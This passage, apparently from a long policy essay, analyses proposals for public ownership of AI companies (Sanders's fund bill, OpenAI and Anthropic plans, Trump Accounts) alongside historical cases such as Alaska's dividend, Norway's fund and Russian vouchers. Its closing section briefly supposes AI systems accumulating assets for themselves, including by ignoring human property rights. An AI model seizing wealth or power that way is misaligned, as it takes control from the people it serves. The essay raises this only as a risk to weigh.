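Growiec and colleagues also relay an argument from Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that shares in AI companies would work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares pay little, but people still have their jobs. The shares should pay a lot if AI replaces workers. This works only if people receive the shares before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards the price will already reflect it.

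### Shared capital and taxed capital

The same paper, from September 2026, compares universal basic capital with a tax on capital that pays for a basic income. In its model, output depends on physical capital and on thinking, which people or AI can do:

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including chips and robots; H is human thinking; and AI is the work of AI software. Neither hardware nor thinking can produce much without the other. Once AI can do every essential task, developers can copy the software onto all the available hardware, so thinking becomes plentiful while hardware stays scarce. Hardware's share of income then approaches 100 per cent, and the shares for human work and AI software approach zero.

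If all the capital belongs to people in the country and the government pays out all the revenue equally, inequality in the long run is

V = (1 − τ)² × V₀

where V is the variance of people's incomes relative to the average, V₀ is what it would be without the tax, and τ is the tax rate. A 50 per cent tax therefore cuts the variance to a quarter.

Suppose that wages have disappeared in the earlier ten-person economy and one person owns all the machines, which earn 2,000. The government could tax her income at 50 per cent and divide the revenue equally among all ten people, or it could take half of her machines and give each of the ten an equal share of them. Either way, her income is 1,100, everyone else's is 100, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.45.

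The two policies lead to different results over time. If the machines' earnings double, the small shareholders automatically get 200 each, while a basic income stays at 100 unless somebody raises it. The owner also has reason to hide income from the tax. If she conceals 800 of her 2,000, the tax brings in only 600 and each person gets 60. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits, and think universal basic capital would give owners better incentives. They call this prediction speculative, and they don't derive it from their equations.

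The model is also slightly too favorable to shared ownership. A majority owner can cheat small shareholders as well as the tax authority, for example by having the company buy overpriced services from another firm she owns outright. And because the model doesn't specify people's preferences, it can't show how much less they would save or invest under either policy.

Its most useful result may be about which assets to share. If software earns a shrinking fraction of income, a tax on the use of AI models would raise less and less relative to the economy, and shares in a company that writes models but rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic largely do at present, could be the wrong thing to own. The result assumes that each input is paid roughly what it contributes, so a developer that stayed far ahead of its rivals might keep charging a high price for its software.

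Growiec and colleagues also discuss *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), in which governments cap the production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". This is another way to fund a guaranteed income, since the machines still belong to private owners. But builders have to pay before the machines exist, which makes the charge harder to dodge than a tax on later profits.

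### Sanders's 50 per cent levy

The most detailed plan for a state fund is U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other things would have to separate their AI business within 90 days. Each AI company would then issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of it.

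This costs the company no cash, but it dilutes existing shareholders. A company with 100 shares has to issue 100 more, so an investor who owned 10 per cent now owns 5. If the company is worth the same as before, her holding loses half its value, whether she is a billionaire or a teacher with a pension fund.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* calls this a one-time tax, but the bill also applies it to shares that a company issues later. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $90 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to build data centres. The company is now worth $100 billion and the fund still owns half, so the fund's stake has risen from $45 billion to $50 billion without the fund investing anything. The earlier private shareholders have lost that $5 billion. They would have good reason to make the company borrow instead,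 which avoids the tax but makes bankruptcy more likely in a bad year.

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares. The Treasury would receive half of every class of share, including those with extra votes, so a founder who holds such shares would not automatically outvote the commission. The commission's representatives on company boards could put safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit, even at other shareholders' expense.

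The President would appoint the seven commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists of candidates. The Senate majority leader would draw up the lists for four seats, and the Speaker of the House would draw up the lists for the other three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party, and the President could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The minority party would have no list of its own, only a right to be consulted on five of the seats, though Sanders's office describes the lists as bipartisan. If one party held the White House and both houses of Congress, it could choose all seven commissioners.

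Citizens would not have their own accounts, shares or votes. The bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average value each year on direct payments and on things like healthcare and housing, but Congress would also have to pass a law each year to release the money. A future Congress could therefore stop the dividend without abolishing it, by not passing that year's law.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The legislative tracker BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since 18 June, when Sanders introduced the bill and it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

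The idea is more popular than its progress suggests. In a July survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling company Verasight, 69 per cent supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). Stanciuc notes that the wording of such questions can affect the answers. Support might well be lower among people who had just heard that their own pension funds would lose shares.

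### What the payments would come to

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations and that a 5 per cent dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or $1,024 each for 341.8 million people. A poor family of four would get about $4,100, which would help but would not be enough to live on.

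If a half stake in the AI companies is worth $7 trillion, the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. The table shows how much each American would receive from a 5 per cent payout on stakes of different sizes.

| Public stake | Value of the fund | Yearly payout | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $43 billion | $2.1 billion | $6 |
| 5% of all the AI companies | $700 billion | $35 billion | $102 |
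| 50% of all the AI companies | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,024 |
| Every share in them | $14 trillion | $700 billion | $2,048 |

No division of today's AI companies would replace people's wages. To pay each adult $40,000 a year, the fund would have to be worth about $216 trillion, roughly 31 times Sanders's estimate. It might grow that large under full automation, but a stake taken now is mainly a claim on future growth. Congress could pay the first $1,000 today without any shares, using about 6.5 per cent of federal revenue.

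Technology companies might struggle to pay even the $350 billion in cash. In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog post against the plan, Cameron (2026) points out that these companies pay few dividends and reinvest their profits instead. Cameron estimates that the promised 5 per cent is about ten times what technology shares typically pay. At 0.5 per cent, the fund would collect $35 billion, or about $100 per American. The companies could pay more, but private shareholders own the other half of the shares and would receive the same dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the public to get $350 billion.

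The fund could also sell shares, although the bill forbids payouts that would require it to do so. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, its stake would fall from 50 to about 30 per cent in ten years. Cameron concludes that the government can't keep using its shares for both influence and income. This objection is strong while AI companies spend everything they have on growth. It would be weaker in a mature industry, where companies with large profits and less to spend them on could pay dividends while the fund kept its votes.

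Cameron also doubts that the shares would still be worth $7 trillion after a government took half of them with the stated aim of being able to slow the companies down. If the share price halved, the payment would halve too.

### OpenAI's fund and the 5 per cent stake

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund could pay its returns directly to citizens. Unlike Sanders's fund, it could also buy shares in companies that use AI, which would protect the public if most of the profits went to those companies rather than to AI developers.

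The plan leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how large the fund would be and where its money would come from. In a June update, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) still described the company's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

Sam Altman had earlier made a more specific proposal, which Gardels also quotes. Companies above a certain size would give a fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value every year. If they issued new shares for this and the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 per cent of each company after ten years and half in a little under thirty. Shareholders would have time to adjust, but people who lost their jobs in the first few years would get very little.

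In July the *Financial Times* reported early talks about OpenAI giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. According to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), other leading AI companies would also contribute 5 per cent stakes, and the arrangement might resemble Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. OpenAI's stake was worth about $42.6 billion, and the deal would probably need an act of Congress.

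By October it was unclear whether anyone still wanted the plan. Cameron cites a newspaper report that Altman had privately rejected it, and a *TIME* interview in which President Trump said he "might" take a stake.

A company may have its own reasons to offer the state some shares. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and voters who expected a dividend from the company might support that.

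### Accounts for children

The United States already has a small version of the personal account. The tax law that Trump signed in July 2025 created Trump Accounts, which hold funds that track American shares. The government deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. From July 2026, families, employers and others can together add up to $5,000 a year. The money generally stays in the account until the year the child turns 18, after which the owner can withdraw it under rules much like those for a retirement account. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) mentions these accounts as one possible place to hold the AI companies' shares.

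The $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years at a 5 per cent return after inflation. That sum would yield $96 a year at 4 per cent. A family that also contributed the full $5,000 every year would have about $143,000, sixty times as much. The accounts give something to children whose parents own nothing, but they would probably widen the gap between those children and richer ones. They also do nothing for today's adults, who would be the first to lose their wages.

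Anthropic's plan ties each measure to the unemployment rate, in three tiers described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. When unemployment is around 5 per cent, every child would get a capital account at birth, and workers would get help such as wage insurance and training. At around 10 per cent, the government would expand unemployment insurance. If unemployment rises beyond historic highs, the options include a basic income, sovereign wealth funds for AI and higher taxes on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that at this point the task changes from providing temporary help to replacing the income of a large part of the workforce.

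In an essay published alongside the plan in June 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that governments' early actions are at least a year behind AI's progress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports his view that a basic income could become necessary if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, and that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for it. Funding a basic income this way would not change who owns the companies' shares or who can vote them.

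These are proposals from a company, not legislation. Sanders's bill overstates Anthropic's commitment to a public fund by listing the company among the industry leaders who support one. Anthropic's *Economic policy responses* includes sovereign wealth funds among its ideas for responding to severe job losses, but says the proposals don't necessarily represent the company's positions.

The order of the tiers makes it harder for people to become owners. The accounts start early but take 18 years to mature, while the large fund starts only after mass unemployment. By then AI shares might cost far more, and workers would have lost much of their bargaining power to demand a share. A government could reduce this risk by acquiring a stake early and delaying the payments.

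### The state as owner and regulator

A government that owns shares in an AI company makes money when the company releases a new model, but it may also have to decide whether that model is safe to release. NBC Palm Springs reported that the White House had already asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. If a restriction like this cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, or $85 billion, a 5 per cent stake would lose about $4 billion and a 50 per cent stake about $43 billion.

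Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't stay neutral towards companies it owns when it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*).

A tax creates some of the same conflict. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21 per cent before deductions and avoidance, so the government already has a larger interest in OpenAI's future profits than a 5 per cent stake would give it. But the tax applies to every company at the same rate, while a stake in the largest developers gives officials a reason to protect those developers from newcomers. The conflict would also be much more serious if millions of people lived on the dividend, because any regulator who slowed the industry would cut their income.

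Owning part of every competitor raises another difficulty. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* objects that the commission's representatives would sit on rival boards with the same official goals, although American law normally bars one person from being a director of two competitors. Sanders's bill forbids the commission from coordinating how rivals compete, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this ban. Enforcing it might also defeat one of the bill's main purposes, which is to let the public slow AI down. The obvious way to do that without helping the fastest rival is to have every company slow down together.

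DeHaven also objects that the funds in Norway and Alaska invest money from resources their governments already owned or controlled, while Sanders would take shares from private investors. The bill's justification is that AI is a public resource, because it was trained on humanity's books, art and code. A court might still have to decide whether the levy was a tax or an unlawful seizure of property.

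The state could avoid much of this dispute by offering companies something in return for shares. The US government paid $8.9 billion for 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (Syed, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fund that would receive a stake of 1 to 5 per cent in companies that accept major public research grants, computing power or government contracts. Companies could refuse, which makes the deal fairer, but the most profitable ones need the state least and might stay out.

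AI shares could also fall, and a fund that owned half of each company would take half of the loss. Sanders's office says that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government, but this is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. If the shares lost 60 per cent of their value, the yearly payment would drop from $1,024 to about $410. The bill bases payments on the average of the past year's month-end values, which would soften a brief fall but not one that lasted for years. A fund with a wider range of investments, like the one OpenAI describes, would be safer for people who depended on it.

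### People in other countries

OpenAI's fund is for "every citizen", the government's deposits in Trump Accounts are for American citizens, and Sanders's payments are for "the American people". Congress would have to decide whether "the American people" includes immigrants. All three plans would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity.

This result is especially awkward for Sanders because his bill says that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity". Plenty of the books and code that AI companies used came from other countries. If the same $350 billion were split among everyone on Earth, each person would get about $42 a year.

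Most governments couldn't copy his plan, because they have no large AI companies whose shares they could take. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by Mark Garman for a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone, with each large company's contribution depending on its sales in the country. Garman wants to stop companies from avoiding the contribution by moving abroad, but the same rule would also let a country claim part of a foreign company that sells there. Poor countries would still receive little, because they don't buy much.

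A company can choose to pay people in any country. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away a large part of their profits if these ever became enormous, for instance more than 1 per cent of the world's output. If one company earned $6 trillion a year, about 5 per cent of what the world now produces, and divided a fifth of it equally among everyone, each person would get about $145 a year. An American would hardly notice the money, but a family of four living on $3,000 a year would have almost a fifth more to spend.

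The promise costs a company almost nothing while such profits look unlikely, so the best time to ask for it is early. It would give the recipients an income but no shares or vote. They would also depend on a court in the company's own country to enforce the contract against what might by then be the richest organisation in the world.

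## How shared ownership has lasted in practice

Any plan to share AI's profits would have to last as long as people lived without wages. Some forms of shared ownership are about fifty years old and still hold a great deal of wealth. Still, a common objection is that shared ownership doesn't last, and since 1990 people who needed money have sold their shares, insiders have gotten the best assets, governments have spent the income, and opponents have repealed schemes after winning elections. The forms that have lasted differ from the failures mainly in who may sell and who decides where the income goes.

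### Russia's vouchers

In 1992 the Russian government began giving away much of the country's industry. The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians* reports that 144 million people received vouchers with a face value of about $25 each, to use before July 1994. Holders could exchange their vouchers for shares in the company they worked for, bid for shares in another company at a public auction, put the vouchers in an investment fund, or sell them.

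Everyone got the same voucher, but at a terrible time. Prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, which wiped out most families' savings, and many employers paid wages months late. A family short of food had good reason to sell its voucher rather than wait for a possible dividend. In June 1994, The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported that 12 per cent of Russians had done nothing with their vouchers and another 12 per cent had given them away. Others had put theirs in unlicensed funds whose directors disappeared with the proceeds.

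Insiders did much better. At most companies, managers and workers chose an option that let them buy 51 per cent of the shares at a low fixed price. According to *Voucher Privatization Funds*, about 500 investment funds collected 23.2 per cent of all vouchers but ended up with only 5.7 per cent of the shares in privatised companies, because they had to pay the higher prices at open auctions. Those prices probably don't explain the whole gap, because the state kept some shares and insiders paid cash for others, so the funds would have owned less than 23.2 per cent even if everyone had paid the same price.

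Outsiders who did get shares had little say. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* surveyed 148 funds with holdings in about 5,000 companies and concluded that the funds had fairly little influence on how insiders ran the companies. Ordinary workers were insiders too, and at first they owned a lot. But managers knew far more about what their companies were worth, and could buy shares from workers who were waiting for their pay.

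The fortunes of Russia's oligarchs are weaker evidence against vouchers, because many came from a separate scheme in 1995. In that scheme, the government put up stakes in large resource companies as collateral for bank loans it never repaid. One bank got 38 per cent of Norilsk Nickel, a huge mining company, for a loan of about $170 million. Still, the vouchers had not created a large class of small owners who could have objected.

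### Alaska Native corporations

In 1971 the US Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's indigenous peoples by transferring about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new companies, including 12 regional and about 200 village corporations. Roughly 80,000 people became shareholders, most of them with 100 shares in a regional corporation and 100 in a village corporation. They could leave the shares to their heirs but couldn't sell them for 20 years.

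As the end of the ban approached, many shareholders feared that poor families would sell their shares and that outsiders would end up with the land. In 1988 Congress extended the ban unless holders of a majority of a corporation's voting shares chose to lift it. Shareholders in the regional corporations have kept the ban. Several of these corporations' shareholders also voted to issue new shares to people born after 1971, who had owned shares only if they inherited them, even though this reduced existing shareholders' fraction of the company.

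A ban on selling shares is easier to defend because the people it restricts may want it themselves. A shareholder might want to sell in a bad year and still be glad that her neighbours can't. But the ban lasted partly because not voting had the same effect as voting to keep it. Many shareholders also cared about the land for reasons other than money, as their families had hunted and fished there for generations, and few people would feel that way about a share in a data centre.

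The ban on selling shares did nothing to prevent bad management. Unhappy shareholders couldn't sell, and nobody could buy a failing corporation and replace its managers. Several corporations lost a lot of money in the 1980s, and one of the regional corporations, Bering Straits, went through bankruptcy. Congress helped by letting the corporations sell their tax losses to profitable companies.

The settlement did spread the risk that a region's land would hold few valuable resources. A regional corporation that earns money from timber or minerals generally has to share 70 per cent of that revenue among all 12 corporations, in proportion to their original numbers of shareholders. A region without oil therefore gets part of the revenue from a region that has it. People who held AI shares would need similar protection in case their company did poorly.

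### Alaska's dividend

The state of Alaska has a separate scheme for all its residents, the Permanent Fund. Freeman describes it as the only sovereign wealth fund that regularly pays residents. Voters created it in 1976 by amending the state constitution, and at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues must now go into it. The legislature can spend the fund's income, but it can't spend the principal without another amendment.

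The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) sets out how the dividend works. The first payments, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone, after the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier plan that paid more to long-standing residents. Under a formula in state law, half of 21 per cent of the fund's total net income over five years goes to dividends, which the state divides equally among eligible residents. If the fund earned $24 billion in five years, 21 per cent would be $5.04 billion. Half of that, $2.52 billion, would go to dividends, or roughly $3,800 for each of about 660,000 people.

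The state followed the formula for more than three decades. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed spending the fund's income on state government. But in 2016, with the state facing a large deficit, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the money for dividends from an estimated $1.362 billion to $695.65 million. Residents got $1,022 each, about half of what they had expected.

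One serving legislator and two former ones sued, arguing that the dividend law committed the money automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The court ruled against them because Alaska's constitution forbids the state from reserving revenue for a particular purpose in advance, and it found that the 1976 exception covers deposits into the fund but not payments from it. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

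Since the ruling, legislators have typically paid a smaller dividend than the formula amount, according to Smith's *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (2026). In April 2026 the state House rejected a dividend of about $3,800, which would have cost nearly $2.5 billion, and approved $1,500. Senator Bert Stedman wanted to repair school buildings instead of sending out large cheques, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The final dividend was $1,200, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). After inflation, that is worth about a third of the 1982 payment.

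The amount is also hard to plan around. The Juneau Empire's *This year's official Permanent Fund dividend* reported that it fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,312 a year later. Some residents spend the money on a holiday, according to Fortune (2025), while others rely on it to help with the high cost of food and fuel.

The fund itself has done well. It held $91.9 billion in June 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), or about $139,000 for each eligible resident. Alaska has no personal income tax or state sales tax, and the fund now pays for more than 60 per cent of the general budget. The Senate president, Gary Stevens, argues that receiving public services without paying those taxes is also a kind of dividend. But the gap between $3,800 and $1,200 costs every family of four $10,400, rich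 or poor, while an income tax would take more from rich families.

The income is also less secure than the principal. A simple majority of legislators can spend the fund's reserve of past earnings, according to *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report*. That reserve held about $18 billion in June 2026. Legislators had skipped that year's transfer of about $1.5 billion meant to protect the principal against inflation, so that money remains in the reserve, where they can spend it.

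Alaskans cannot sell their future dividends individually, but they could have done so collectively. *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* (Stone, 2026) reports that Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend in return for a final payment of $10,000 each. He would ask the legislature to pass the plan if most applicants for the next dividend agreed, according to the Wrangell Sentinel's *Walker's $10K final PFD a plausible political proposal*. Walker and his running mate defended the plan in *A PFD proposal, not a mandate*, pointing out that the fund would remain intact. The $10,000 equals about eight years of dividends at the 2026 amount, or less than three at the formula amount. People who urgently needed money might well have accepted it, and children not yet born would have received nothing.

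Walker didn't win. According to Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column| The fiscal amendment*, the governor-elect, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, wants to amend the constitution's rules for the fund. Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, fears that merging the principal with the spendable reserve would, on its own, protect government spending but not families. He wants the constitution to reserve half of each year's withdrawal for residents, currently about $3,000 each. Kreiss-Tomkins has said he would consider a constitutional dividend as part of a wider compromise.

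### Norway's fund

Norway chose to save its oil money rather than pay it out to individuals. Parliament set up a fund for it in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about 3.9 million kroner, or $440,000, for each of Norway's 5.6 million people.

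Norway's government puts its net income from oil and gas into a fund that invests only abroad. Under a 2001 rule, what the government spends from the fund, averaged over good and bad years, may not exceed the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4 per cent and lowered the estimate to 3 per cent in 2017. Three per cent of the fund is now about 660 billion kroner a year, or roughly $13,000 per person. A family of four could probably live on its share, but the money goes into the national budget with ordinary taxes rather than directly to households.

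The rule isn't in the constitution, and a majority in parliament could drop it. It has lasted partly because the main parties agree on it, and partly because investing abroad makes it harder for politicians to use the fund to rescue companies at home. Norwegians also pay high taxes, which gives them a reason to care how the government spends its money.

However, the rule has been fairly easy to follow because the fund has grown so fast that 3 per cent of it pays for more each decade. The government has rarely had to make deep cuts to comply. The fund lost 278 billion kroner in the third quarter of 2026 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter*, 2026), but that was only a little over 1 per cent of its value. Nobody knows whether voters would still accept the rule if the fund shrank for twenty years.

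### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden tried to build shared ownership out of private companies. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, the main confederation of trade unions, proposed that larger companies issue new shares every year worth 20 per cent of their profits. Funds controlled by the unions would hold the shares permanently. The funds would own half of a company after 35 years if its yearly profit equalled 10 per cent of its value, or after about 18 years if it equalled 20 per cent.

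Business owners fought the plan, and the Social Democrats, the unions' allies, lost power in 1976 for the first time in 44 years, though the plan was not their only problem. When they returned to government in the 1980s, they passed a much weaker version. Five regional funds, paid for by a tax on high profits and a small payroll charge, bought shares on the stock market. Each could hold no more than 8 per cent of the votes in a listed company, and payments into the funds would stop in 1990. During the parliamentary debate in 1983, the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, was there to defend the funds, but a photographer caught him writing a rude poem about them.

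Sweden's wage-earner funds owned only a few per cent of the stock market when a centre-right government took office after the 1991 election and abolished them. Some of the money went to foundations for scientific research.

The funds had powerful opponents and few committed supporters. Workers had no personal shares and received no dividend, so they lost nothing they would have noticed when the government abolished the funds. A general turn to the right could explain the repeal too, but the same government kept Sweden's public pension funds, which also owned shares and supported pensions that millions of people expected to receive.

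Later in the 1990s, Sweden introduced compulsory personal pension accounts, which receive 2.5 per cent of a worker's pay. Freeman considers this a more successful way to spread ownership. Savers choose among investment funds but can't take the money out before they retire, and the accounts have survived governments of both left and right. A few fund companies defrauded their savers, so the accounts haven't protected everyone from insiders. And because the contributions come from wages, somebody who never had a job would have little or nothing in her account.

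### Employee ownership in the United States

American companies can give workers a stake through an employee stock ownership plan, a trust that holds shares for them, usually until they leave or retire. Freeman reports that tax breaks started the growth of these plans, which levelled off at about 10 per cent of private-sector jobs after Congress reduced the breaks in the 1980s. A broader count that includes similar plans gives 15.5 million workers in 2015, or 13 per cent.

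Those workers' stakes were worth $286 billion, about a fifth of the value of their companies. That is roughly $18,500 per worker, which would yield $740 a year at a 4 per cent return. Freeman estimates that extending employee ownership and profit-sharing more widely might add about 5 per cent to the median worker's income.

Freeman cites a review of many studies that found a small positive link between employee ownership and company performance. In surveys from 2002 to 2014, 2.3 per cent of workers with a stake in their company had been laid off, compared with 9.9 per cent of those without one. Some of that difference may exist because well-run companies are more likely to share ownership.

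Workers also have good reason not to invest too much of their savings in their employer. If the company fails, they lose their jobs and those savings together. At United Airlines, employees accepted lower pay in 1994 in return for 55 per cent of the company, which went bankrupt in 2002. Many workers with shares or options therefore cash them in quickly, which is sensible for each of them but leaves fewer long-term owners.

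Pension funds avoid much of this risk by holding shares in many companies. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker estimated that American workers owned about 35 per cent of the country's shares through such funds, and he expected them to own at least 50 per cent by 1985. According to Freeman, the proportion stopped growing just above 35 per cent.

Full automation would create a more basic problem for employee ownership, because there would be no employees. A worker who leaves usually receives the value of her shares and stops being an owner. If a machine took her job, she would not share in the later profits from its work.

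### Which designs resisted which failures

| | Did people sell when poor? | Did insiders do better? | Did the state divert the income? | Did opponents end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian vouchers | Yes | Yes, by a lot | No | No, it closed in 1994 as planned |
| Alaska Native corporations | No, sales stayed illegal | Managers faced few checks | No | No |
| Alaska's dividend | No, residents can't sell | No | Yes, most of it | No, but they cut it |
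| Norway's fund | No, nobody has a share | No | It goes to the state by design | No |
| Swedish wage-earner funds | No, nobody had a share | No | No | Yes |
| US employee ownership | Many cash out early | Managers tend to hold more | No | No, but Congress cut the tax breaks |

A ban on sales has worked wherever governments tried it, but it leaves somebody other than the owners in charge of the wealth. Shareholders in the Native corporations depend on the managers because they can't sell their shares, and residents of Alaska and Norway depend on their legislatures.

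Personal property has been harder to take away than a promise of payment. Alaska's governor halved the dividend with one veto, but he couldn't have taken half of the Native corporations' shares that way. Sweden's funds had no individual owners and were abolished after one election. Norway's fund has lasted without individual owners, perhaps because it pays for so much of the budget that any government would need the money. Alaska's politicians protect their state's fund more carefully than the dividend for the same reason. The six cases differ in too many other ways to settle the matter, but they suggest that a government will protect the wealth it needs, though not necessarily the people who are supposed to benefit from it.

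The most durable design would probably combine several of these features. Each person would own a share she couldn't sell in a diversified fund, and the constitution would protect both the principal and the payments. Constitutional protection needn't fix the payments forever. In November 2026, Minnesota's voters amended their constitution to raise a 168-year-old state trust's payments to schools by about 40 per cent, according to *Minnesota Voters Approve Permanent School Fund Amendment* (Canizares, 2026).

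### Oil and AI as sources of public wealth

Supporters of public AI funds often point to the oil funds of Norway and Alaska. Cameron replies that AI companies are too different from oil fields for the comparison to work, and is right on several points.

Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent, and they still drill there because the oil can't move. But an AI company could put its next data centre in another country, or move its patents and its legal home. It can't move its customers so easily, which is a reason to tax it where it makes its sales. Tom Begich for Alaska, the campaign site of a candidate for governor, lists 36 American states that already tax internet companies this way. Alaska's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have raised between $25 million and $65 million a year, or at most about $100 per resident.

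Ownership is a bigger difference, as DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out. Norway claimed the seabed in 1963, before anyone had found much oil there, and Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, its largest oil field. Sanders's proposed law, which would make private AI companies issue shares to the public, is closer to Meidner's plan than to Norway's fund, and would probably provoke the same kind of opposition. Meidner's plan would have taken decades to acquire a half stake in a typical company, while Sanders's would do so at once.

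Oil revenue also arrives as cash, which a fund can spread across thousands of companies. A public stake in AI would start as shares in a few companies from one industry. Norway's fund lost 23 per cent in the 2008 global financial crisis, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002. Norway could wait for prices to recover, but a fund that people relied on for food and rent might have to sell shares while prices were low.

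In one way, AI could be a better source of public wealth than oil, because an oil field runs out while the income from AI might keep growing for a long time. A fund can also eventually do without its original source of income. Alaska's fund received $535 million in mineral royalties in the 2026 financial year but earned $8.2 billion on its investments. A government could likewise sell its AI shares gradually and buy a broad mix of investments, though it would give up its votes in the AI companies as it did so.

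Alaska's budget may be the best guide to how governments would spend a public AI fund. Because the state doesn't tax wages, its legislators have to choose every year between paying residents and paying for schools out of the same fund. Most governments avoid that choice by taxing wages. Under full automation there would be hardly any wages to tax, so a public AI fund might have to support hospitals, schools and the police as well as every household. When legislators cut residents' payments to fund schools, Alaskans still have income from their jobs, which few people would have under full automation.

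Timing also matters. Alaska's voters created their fund in 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline, when nobody yet depended on the money. Russians received their vouchers during an economic collapse and had to decide within two years what to do with them. If a government waited until wages had disappeared to hand out AI shares, many people would be as desperate for cash as Russians were in 1992, and they would probably sell their shares unless the law banned it.

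## AI systems as workers and as rival owners

Even if people shared all their wealth equally, humanity might not keep it. The sixth premise of the owner-class argument is that AI systems would not come to own the assets and keep the income themselves. They could acquire the assets gradually, by earning and saving within the law, or suddenly, by ignoring human property rights.

### The landed aristocracy

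In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge compared humanity's position to that of the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital, then farmland, and lived on the rents. They also controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost most of their importance, in many countries without a revolution. This happened even though factories, canals and railways needed huge investments, and the aristocrats, who already had the money, seemed likely to end up owning them.

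Landowners fell behind partly because the most profitable kind of capital changed. If a landowner's £100,000 of farmland grew in value by 2 per cent a year and a mill owner's £5,000 grew by 10 per cent a year, the mill owner would be richer after about 40 years. Full automation might similarly make a fortune for whoever owned assets that hardly exist yet, while today's owners were left with assets that, like farmland then, grew much more slowly.

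Millidge doubts that anyone can really buy a piece of every new industry, as landowners might have tried to do by selling their fields, because new companies produce most of the growth when industries are emerging, while ordinary investors mainly hold established ones. Many of the best new businesses also need little outside money. An industrialist could borrow enough to buy one mill, then use its profits to buy the next. An AI agent that rented its computing power by the hour might build a company the same way, without selling shares to humans.

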